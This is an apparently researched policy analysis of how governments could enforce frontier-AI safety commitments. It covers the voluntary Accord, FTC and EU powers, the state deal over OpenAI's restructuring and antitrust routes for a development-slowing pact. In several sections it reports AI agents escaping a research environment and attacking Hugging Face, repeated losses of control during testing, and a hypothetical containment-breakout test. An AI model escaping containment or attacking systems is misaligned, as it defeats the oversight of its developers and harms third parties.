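The external auditor could provide the verification that the other clauses lack. But National Law Review notes that the Accord sets no testing methods or reporting requirements and does not oblige companies to publish audit reports. An audit might therefore satisfy the company but give the government and the public no information. CFIUS can avoid this by requiring a company to pay for an outside monitor that the government approves and that reports to the government. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, similarly wants the Accord's auditors to report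 to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* This change would probably improve verification more than rewriting all the other clauses, because someone outside the company would have a reason to read the results.

The board committee might allow some enforcement, though by shareholders rather than the government. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings can be liable to their company, and an auditor's written report would be hard to overlook. Shareholder suits over such failures are difficult to win and usually concern violations of law. The Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so a shareholder would have little in its text to rely on.

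The promise to hold regular meetings is the easiest to check but the least useful for safety, because the companies could meet every month without agreeing on anything.

The government cannot enforce any of the clauses. CFIUS, by contrast, can fine a company up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each breach of a mitigation agreement. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaking one. The Commerce Department's suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that the administration can put pressure on developers in other ways, but the department used export law and had no safety promise to enforce.

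Martin's larger objection, about effectiveness, is that a company will move money and computing power toward safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent making models more capable. Anthropic lost $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to its leaked prospectus, and it has tied up much of its cash in infrastructure. A company in that position has strong reasons to keep releasing better models. This is a good argument against relying on goodwill, but it may understate how much a safety failure can cost a developer. Anthropic lost all sales of its newest model for more than two weeks in June after a reported bypass.

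### Could the FTC enforce a promise?

The FTC can sue over deceptive business practices, and a voluntary promise can be the basis of a case. For years it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Under the policy statement on deception that it adopted in 1983, the commission has to show that:

- the company made a claim or left out something important;
- this was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably; and
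- it was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers chose to do.

The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It can also demand internal documents while it investigates, which the Super Intelligence Force apparently cannot do.

Concrete claims would make the easiest cases. If a developer announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when the auditor had not yet started work, that would be a false statement of fact. A claim to have "robust" controls is closer to an opinion, and the commission would need evidence that customers understood it to mean something specific.

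Timing would also matter. If a company said in September that it sincerely planned an audit, then dropped the plan in March, it would have broken a promise, but its September statement might have been honest. The commission would have a better case if the company was still advertising the audit in April.

Developers could also argue that customers choose a chatbot for its quality and price, and that few have read the Accord. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, weakened this defense when he wrote on X after the signing that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week before the signing, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage. This makes it harder to call safety promises irrelevant to the public, though it does not show that they change what people buy.

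Even if the Federal Trade Commission wins a case, it might not achieve much. A first case usually ends in an order, often one the company negotiates, that forbids the company to repeat the deception and may require outside assessments for up to 20 years. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks the order. Refunds are also hard to get, because the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the commission cannot win them directly in federal court under one section of its statute. The remaining route is slower and requires proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

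Facebook agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order over broken privacy promises, which became final in 2012 and carried no fine. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If the commission followed the same course with an AI developer, the serious penalty would come only after a second round of misconduct. Developers release new models every few months, so a company could release several before it faced that penalty.

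On September 30, the day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it can't have begun as a check on the Accord. Investigators could still use what they learn about the companies' safeguards to judge whether later claims are true.

It is uncertain whether the commission would bring such a case. Its chair is also a vice chair of the task force that works with the companies on the Accord, so he would have to act against firms he is helping to comply. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

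Other laws cover some of the same conduct. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, says existing security laws would punish companies for neglect. Safety advocates told The News International that those laws apply only after the damage is done. For example, plaintiffs filed the class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face more than two months after the break-in.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, so the state does not have to show that the developer misled a consumer.

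### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models whether or not they have signed voluntary commitments. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, test a model itself. It can bring in outside experts and request access to the source code. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

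Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, its maximum fine would be about $138 million. That is far more than the FTC could usually obtain for a first deception, but small beside the company's $8 billion operating loss. For a large developer, the threat of losing the European market probably matters more. The power to fine took effect only in August 2026, so little is known about how the Commission will use it.

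The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use its adherence to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission then focuses on whether it is following the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them another way, and it can expect more questions. The Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

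Companies responded differently to the code than to the Accord. According to the blogger thezvi in *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI backed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the others overreach. Meta refused to sign the code but signed the Accord a year later. The comparison is imperfect because the documents differ in length and subject, but it fits the view that companies sign more readily when nobody can hold them to the text.

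thezvi welcomed the code because it added an enforcement mechanism to the companies' existing safety commitments. Strictly, the mechanism comes from the Act. A signatory that ignored the code would face a case for breaking the law, and Meta could face the same kind of case without having signed.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Speed is the best argument for the Accord. The companies signed it 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and by early December they had dates for hiring auditors. Congress was unlikely to match that. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 but could not fine a model provider until 2026.

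Rules also need to be flexible, because developers change their training methods quickly and a detailed rule may cover a technique that nobody uses by the time it takes effect. National Law Review argues that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing would probably stay relevant longer than instructions on how to build a model. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. A voluntary period could also show legislators which kinds of audit work before they make any compulsory. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start".

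In July 2023 seven companies, including four of the Accord's six signatories, made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. Fortune (2023) reported that some of these commitments called for third-party oversight but did not settle who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that officials had known it would not be enough, which is why Biden followed it with an executive order. Trump later revoked the order. Three years after the 2023 pledge, the Accord also did not settle who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable.

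The 2023 commitments also did not prevent the incidents of 2026. Sanger writes that, by the companies' own accounts, their layered warning systems have clearly failed. He adds that the companies discovered nearly all the incidents afterward. This weakens the idea that more internal controls will be enough without outside checks, though it does not prove that the pledges were useless, since nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them.

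A law could require controls and an independent audit while leaving the methods to the companies and their evaluators, so a system can be flexible without being voluntary. The EU does roughly this by combining binding duties with an optional code. Speed is a better reason than flexibility to begin with a pledge, but it doesn't justify keeping the audits private. The six companies could name their auditors and publish the scope of each audit by January 31 without waiting for Congress.

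## How have public authorities approved agreements over a developer's ownership and control?

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI restructure in exchange for commitments on safety and governance. Both offices left it to a committee of OpenAI's own nonprofit board to judge whether the company's models were safe. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for 15 months before concluding that it had no power to investigate.

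### The restructuring of OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit would have kept some shares but lost control.

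Delaware and California both acted under charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable trusts, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. Neither official licenses AI models, but either could have gone to court to protect the charity, and a long lawsuit would have been a serious problem for a company trying to raise money.

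Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's planned conversion. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described his state's year-and-a-half review as a "robust investigation" in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition advanced "serious misconceptions". By then, the company had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, a change Delaware attributes to prompting by the two attorneys general.

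Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these commitments, most of which also appear in Delaware's announcement:

- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
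- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require protective measures. It can even halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, but may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior executives are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.
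- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own special rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

These terms are much firmer than those of the White House Accord, because either party can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court and neither can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. Many of the terms are also easy to check. Without testing a model, a lawyer can find out who sits on which board or whether the annual report has appeared. Two offices that do not test AI could therefore bind a frontier developer, much as CFIUS can.

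However, the nonprofit's control depends on a special class of shares, which the nonprofit's board can decide to give up.

### What the attorneys general left to OpenAI

Delaware hired a bank to examine whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly. Neither state's account mentions an equivalent adviser on AI safety. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that both offices had raised safety concerns with OpenAI in September 2025, warning it about risks to children and teenagers. But the commitments the offices obtained cover who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider. They do not include a finding that OpenAI's past decisions were sound or that its tests would detect a dangerous model.

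In the memorandum, Bonta's office wrote that it was "solely relying" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted were true. If OpenAI left out a material fact, the office's promise not to object would no longer hold. That gives the company a reason to be honest, but officials would have to discover an omission before they could act on it.

California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice. Launching a new model does not require that notice, even if the model is dangerous. To have experts examine a model before launch, Bonta would have to find another way to pay them and persuade or compel OpenAI to give them access.

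In Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), Jennings said she expected a safety expert among the independent board members to report any issues to her immediately. Her office would also monitor the company every quarter, and she was ready to sue. But the expert would be a director of the organization under supervision. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to tell the state about material changes to the safety committee's authority, but does not require the committee to report its findings. Officials can ask about those findings at the quarterly meetings, but they would need to know what to ask.

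### Critics of the deal

In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had urged both officials to reject the plan. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, was more favorable. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, mainly because the safety committee can stop a release. The coalition still doubted that the committee would use this power well. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, and the memorandum describes their authority partly by referring to an unpublished document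 from September 2024.

The coalition also objected that the nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors. People who sit on both boards are supposed to supervise themselves. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, so a director could lose their seat for putting safety first.

Money might also influence the nonprofit, which received a stake worth about $130 billion, or 26% of the company, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee toward speed. The nonprofit would use the proceeds for charity, but its directors would still have a financial reason to approve a profitable model.

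The attorneys general's terms had already partly addressed the objection about overlapping boards. Within a year, a second director would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and directors on both boards would receive annual training on their separate duties. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent. These protections are modest because the company's chief compliance officer helps provide the training and its board decides which directors count as independent.

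The states also stood to gain economically from accommodating OpenAI. The memorandum credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, and the first commitment in it is to keep both headquarters in the state. Delaware's governor said he was proud that OpenAI would remain a Delaware company (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). The charity is meant to serve humanity as a whole, which gains little from a headquarters in San Francisco. Despite their states' economic interest, both attorneys general investigated the company a year later.

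### The deal's first year

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, meeting the deadline for a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. That made two such directors out of 11, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company. The two bankers who joined in July sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's.

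The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly, although the critics claim it does. It also does not protect the company's internal safety teams. The critics say OpenAI dissolved one of these teams, Preparedness, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did not breach the memorandum on either point, because the terms the attorneys general negotiated do not cover them.

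The July attack itself, for which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a research environment, was a harder test. Bonta announced an investigation and then served a subpoena, which he described as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had served its own subpoena.

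California sued on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI also says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, when Hugging Face informed it.

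Under the 2025 deal, the safety committee's chair receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but the company could not pass on something its own staff had missed. The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped either, because the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees safety during development, so it could have demanded better containment beforehand, but there is no public record of whether it tried.

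The state also seems to have had poor access to information. OpenAI had promised to provide "timely information about its operations" for its regular meetings with Bonta's office. According to the complaint, the company answered Bonta's later subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes this. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep engaging constructively with the attorney general, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that every major AI lab had identified the same problem.

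California brought the case under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to ordinary businesses as well as charities. It could have sued on these grounds without the 2025 memorandum, in which Bonta reserved all his rights. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A count based on the number of people misled could be far higher. A court order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

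No court has ruled on the allegations, and neither state appears to have amended its 2025 terms. If the states do amend them, the most useful addition might be to require OpenAI to report serious incidents directly to the attorneys general and to let them send in technical experts afterward. Without these provisions, officials can enforce the structure they negotiated but must rely on OpenAI, or on people it harms, to learn whether that structure works.

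### The panel to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract at the same time as the restructuring. Previously, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration. Under the October 2025 contract, an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration.

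The panel's verdict would have affected Microsoft's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research. Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner.

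The companies did not announce how they would choose the experts, who would pay them or what evidence they would see, and they published no test for AGI. Experts applying the charter's definition would argue about which work counts as economically valuable and how to compare a model with a person doing it. In 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could have assessed better than an AI researcher.

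The panel would have been a private arbiter of a commercial contract. No public authority had a role in appointing it, and California's memorandum does not mention it. It would have decided whether a model was capable enough to count as AGI, not whether the model was safe to release.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract again. OpenAI's revenue payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft's license to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. This removed the panel's main financial purpose. It is unclear whether the panel remains in place for the narrower issue of research methods, and the companies do not appear to have named any members.

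### Microsoft and OpenAI before the CMA

The CMA began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Microsoft had supported his return, which raised the question of how much control it had over OpenAI.

British law lets the CMA investigate a deal as a merger only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control and the deal meets certain size tests. The three levels of control, from lowest to highest, are material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and a controlling interest, which is usually a majority of votes. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger.

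In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when it first invested $1 billion. The deadline for reviewing that step had passed, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained the power to determine OpenAI's policy. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because OpenAI had recently become less dependent on it for computing power. Joel Bamford, who led the CMA's merger work, stressed that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

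The CMA examined four other AI partnerships in 2024, and jurisdiction ended three of those cases too.

| Partnership | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | No jurisdiction | Microsoft's small stake did not give it material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared | Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
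| Amazon and Anthropic | No jurisdiction | The deal did not meet the size tests |
| Google and Anthropic | No jurisdiction | Google did not have material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | No jurisdiction | Microsoft had not moved beyond the influence it gained in 2019 |

The CMA assessed the substance of a deal only in the Inflection case, where it considered whether the deal would harm competition. It would have applied the same test to Microsoft and OpenAI. Technical evidence could have mattered, for example on whether rival models were good substitutes for OpenAI's, but a merger review does not cover the safety of those models.

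Under the rules, regulators can easily miss a partnership that grows gradually. In 2019 OpenAI was a research lab with few products, and a regulator had little reason to worry about its competitors. By the time the partnership mattered to competition, the deadline for reviewing Microsoft's first investment had passed. Microsoft held 27% of the new company after the October 2025 restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The CMA could still examine a later step that gave Microsoft actual control.

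The CMA was better equipped for technical work than the attorneys general, since it employs data scientists and had already published studies of the market for AI models. But it lacked jurisdiction, so it could not impose conditions on Microsoft and OpenAI. The attorneys general, Bonta and Jennings, obtained conditions because OpenAI needed them not to object.

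## Could a government approve an agreement between developers to slow down?

In the United States, the Justice Department or the FTC could tell developers that it doesn't plan to challenge an agreement to slow down, but the developers' customers could still sue. For strong protection against private suits, developers would need an act of Congress or an agreement sponsored by the president under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. As of early December 2026, neither appears to exist for AI pacing. Four subscribers have already sued, claiming that the developers' public statements amount to an illegal agreement.

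### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with non-democratic governments. A developer can let evaluators in without involving its competitors, so antitrust is mainly a problem for coordination between developers.

According to Holland & Knight, that coordination could take the form of capability checkpoints. A model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass agreed alignment checks before its developer trained it further or released it. Developers might also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or their use of AI to improve AI.

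Amodei recognized the legal problem and wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as covering talks about joint limits on the pace of development. That sounds much less narrow, because developers that agree on when to launch give up some of the competition between them, whereas a developer that warns a rival about a weakness in its safeguards is sharing information.

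### Why a delay can count as a restriction of output

Any company may delay its own product, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when competitors agree to do so and the agreement unreasonably restrains trade. If four developers agree to hold back their next models, subscribers pay the same price for older ones, and no developer has to worry that a rival will launch first. An antitrust lawyer would compare this agreement to one between carmakers to build fewer cars.

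Courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. Some kinds, such as price fixing and "naked" restrictions of output (those that are not part of any wider, legitimate cooperation), are illegal per se. This means that a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can respond that it also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

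For a pacing agreement, the choice between these approaches could decide the case. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund shared safety research while each developer sets its own timetable. A court would probably view the second much more favorably, even if the same concern about safety motivated both.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defense than it might appear. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society banned competitive bidding because it feared that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled that the society could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers for poor defendants jointly refused new cases until the government raised their pay. The Court held that this boycott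 was per se illegal, even if their cause was worthy.

Enforcers also have reason to distrust agreements to delay technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. The carmakers had allegedly delayed technology that would protect the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might harm it. Officials would have to look well beyond an agreement's wording to tell the difference.

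Developers could argue for the rule of reason if they made the delay a small part of a real research project. Courts allow some restrictions that are reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint venture, and they hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have rarely seen. The developers would still have to explain how the arrangement benefits competition, for example by making products more reliable, and show why the research required a common delay.

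### A hypothetical pact

Suppose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI choose a test in which a model works on a programming problem inside an isolated computer system. If any of their unreleased models breaks out in more than five of 100 runs, its developer must tell the other three. For the next three months, none of the four may release a model more capable than its current best. They use the time to repair their containment systems and share what they learn.

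Under the pact, the developers would exchange safety information, do joint research and accept a common delay. They could probably get the government's support for the first two fairly easily, but getting it for the delay would be difficult.

#### A business review letter

The developers could ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for a business review letter before the agreement takes effect. They would have to describe the agreement in writing and provide the relevant documents, and the Division could ask for more or make its own inquiries. The Division reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter could not approve coordination that had already happened. It normally publishes the request and its answer, although companies can ask it to keep sensitive supporting material confidential.

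To get a favorable letter, the developers must persuade the Division that it has no reason to sue under ordinary antitrust law, since no special legal standard applies. The Division might accept the sharing of test results and repairs but decline to say whether it would sue over the delay. The developers could then go ahead with part of the agreement, or shorten the delay and ask again.

A favorable letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division would greatly reduce the risk of criminal charges, which the department can bring over naked restraints (agreements between competitors that serve only to limit competition). The Division has never prosecuted a company that disclosed everything truthfully and received a favorable letter. The letter would not bar private suits, though courts can treat agency guidance as persuasive, according to Mondaq.

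The decision would fall to Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general. According to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*, he took direct control of the Antitrust Division in the summer of 2026 without formally announcing it or consulting the Senate. An earlier head of the Division, Gail Slater, had left after less than a year. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites the outlet's earlier report that she was ousted after lobbyists took cases to officials above her staff. Developers could therefore receive a letter from one head of the Division, only for the next to disagree with it.

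#### An FTC advisory opinion

The developers could also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The commissioners answer requests that raise new or important issues, and the staff handle the rest. An opinion from the commissioners offers somewhat more protection than a business review letter. If the commissioners withdraw their opinion, they will not pursue a company that gave them all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and promptly stopped the conduct it covered. An opinion from the staff does not bind the commissioners, and neither kind bars private suits.

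The commission might decline to answer the request. Under its rules, a request is usually inappropriate if the commission is already investigating the same conduct, or if an informed answer would take extensive investigation or testing. It is unclear whether the commission's existing inquiry into frontier developers covers coordination between them. Without testing the models, it would also be hard to judge whether a three-month delay is justified.

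#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later expanded, encourages competitors to do research together. Nobody has to approve the project. The parties notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, and the government publishes a notice.

In return, courts must judge the project under the rule of reason. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they can recover only their actual losses instead of the triple damages usual in antitrust cases. A plaintiff who brings a frivolous case may also have to pay the developers' legal fees.

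The joint work on containment would probably qualify, because the law covers research, testing and the exchange of research information. The delay would almost certainly fall outside the law, because its definition of a joint venture excludes most restrictions on how members market their products or conduct their separate research. Developers that notified the government of the research could still face triple damages for agreeing to delay their launches.

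#### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, but the expiry clause exempts section 708, so the power should still be in force in December 2026.

The government would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness for it. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a model that could attack power grids might count as such a threat. A government official would then chair the meetings where the developers drafted the agreement, and officials would keep a full transcript.

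The sponsor must certify that the pact is necessary. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, must also find that the pact's purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement or without any agreement. The three-month period would therefore have to be justified. If the attorney general thought six weeks would be enough, the developers would have to rewrite the pact.

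An approved agreement gives its members a defense against federal and state antitrust suits, including private ones. Plaintiffs could still sue, and the developers would have to prove they had followed the agreement. The defense fails if a plaintiff shows that a member acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, under an agreement that took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The law is mostly about increasing supply, so using it for a pact to hold back products would be more unusual. Such a pact would also need support from an administration whose president called AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

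#### A new statute

Congress could write an exemption that bars both private and state suits. It could also add conditions, such as prior approval by an expert agency, a maximum length for each delay or an expiry date.

The closest bill in September was much narrower. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a report that legislators had added the proposal to the annual defense bill. In the example, the proposal would help the developer warn the other three about the failed test, but it would not protect their agreement to delay.

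Congress could instead require developers to delay. Developers following the same law would not need an agreement with one another, so there would be less need for an antitrust exemption. They can also lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

| Route | Who decides | Effect on private antitrust suits | Likely result for the three-month delay |
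|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Antitrust Division | Suits can go ahead | A refusal to state its intentions, or a request for changes |
| FTC advisory opinion | The commissioners or staff | Suits can go ahead | Possibly no opinion |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody; the parties give notice | Suits can go ahead, with lower damages for covered work | Outside the law's protection |
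| Defense Production Act, section 708 | The president or his delegate, and the attorney general | Members have a defense | Possible if no less restrictive plan would work |
| New statute | Congress | Congress can bar them | Depends on the text |

### What a technical reviewer would have to judge

To judge whether a three-month delay for all four companies was necessary, the Antitrust Division would need help from someone who understands the models.

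That person would first have to check whether the test measures a real danger. Six escapes in 100 runs might mean that the model is good at breaking out of secure systems, or that the developer configured one system badly. The reviewer could examine the full record of each run, repair the test environment and repeat the test. If the escapes stopped, the case for delaying anyone's product would be much weaker.

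The reviewer would then need to see the repair plan. If developers expected to spend three weeks fixing the containment system and three more testing it, the three-month pact would restrict competition for about six weeks longer than necessary. A better version could end the delay as soon as an independent tester confirmed the repair, or after three months at most. The reviewer might also find that the weakness came from the way one company trained its model, which would leave little safety reason to delay the other three companies.

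Delaying releases might also do nothing to reduce the danger, because the pact would let developers keep running unreleased models internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Pausing risky internal testing would address that problem more directly. It might also harm competition less, because the companies would not have to agree on launch dates.

CAISSI could advise on these points, although the business review procedure does not require the Antitrust Division to consult it. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from antitrust specialists, argues that weighing safety against lost competition is outside the agencies' expertise and remit. CAISSI could supply the expertise, but widening the remit would take an act of Congress. Section 708 comes closest to that in current law, because it requires the attorney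 general to consider whether a less restrictive agreement would serve national defense.

### The European test

Article 101 of the EU treaty also prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition, but its third paragraph provides an exception. Companies must show that their agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, and that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the agreement must leave enough competition in the market.

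Companies normally assess for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, since the European Commission stopped granting exemptions on request in 2004. They can ask for informal guidance on a new kind of agreement. Customers can sue, but they lose if the companies prove that the agreement meets all the conditions for exemption. For the hypothetical pact, the companies would need technical evidence that a three-month delay for all four was indispensable.

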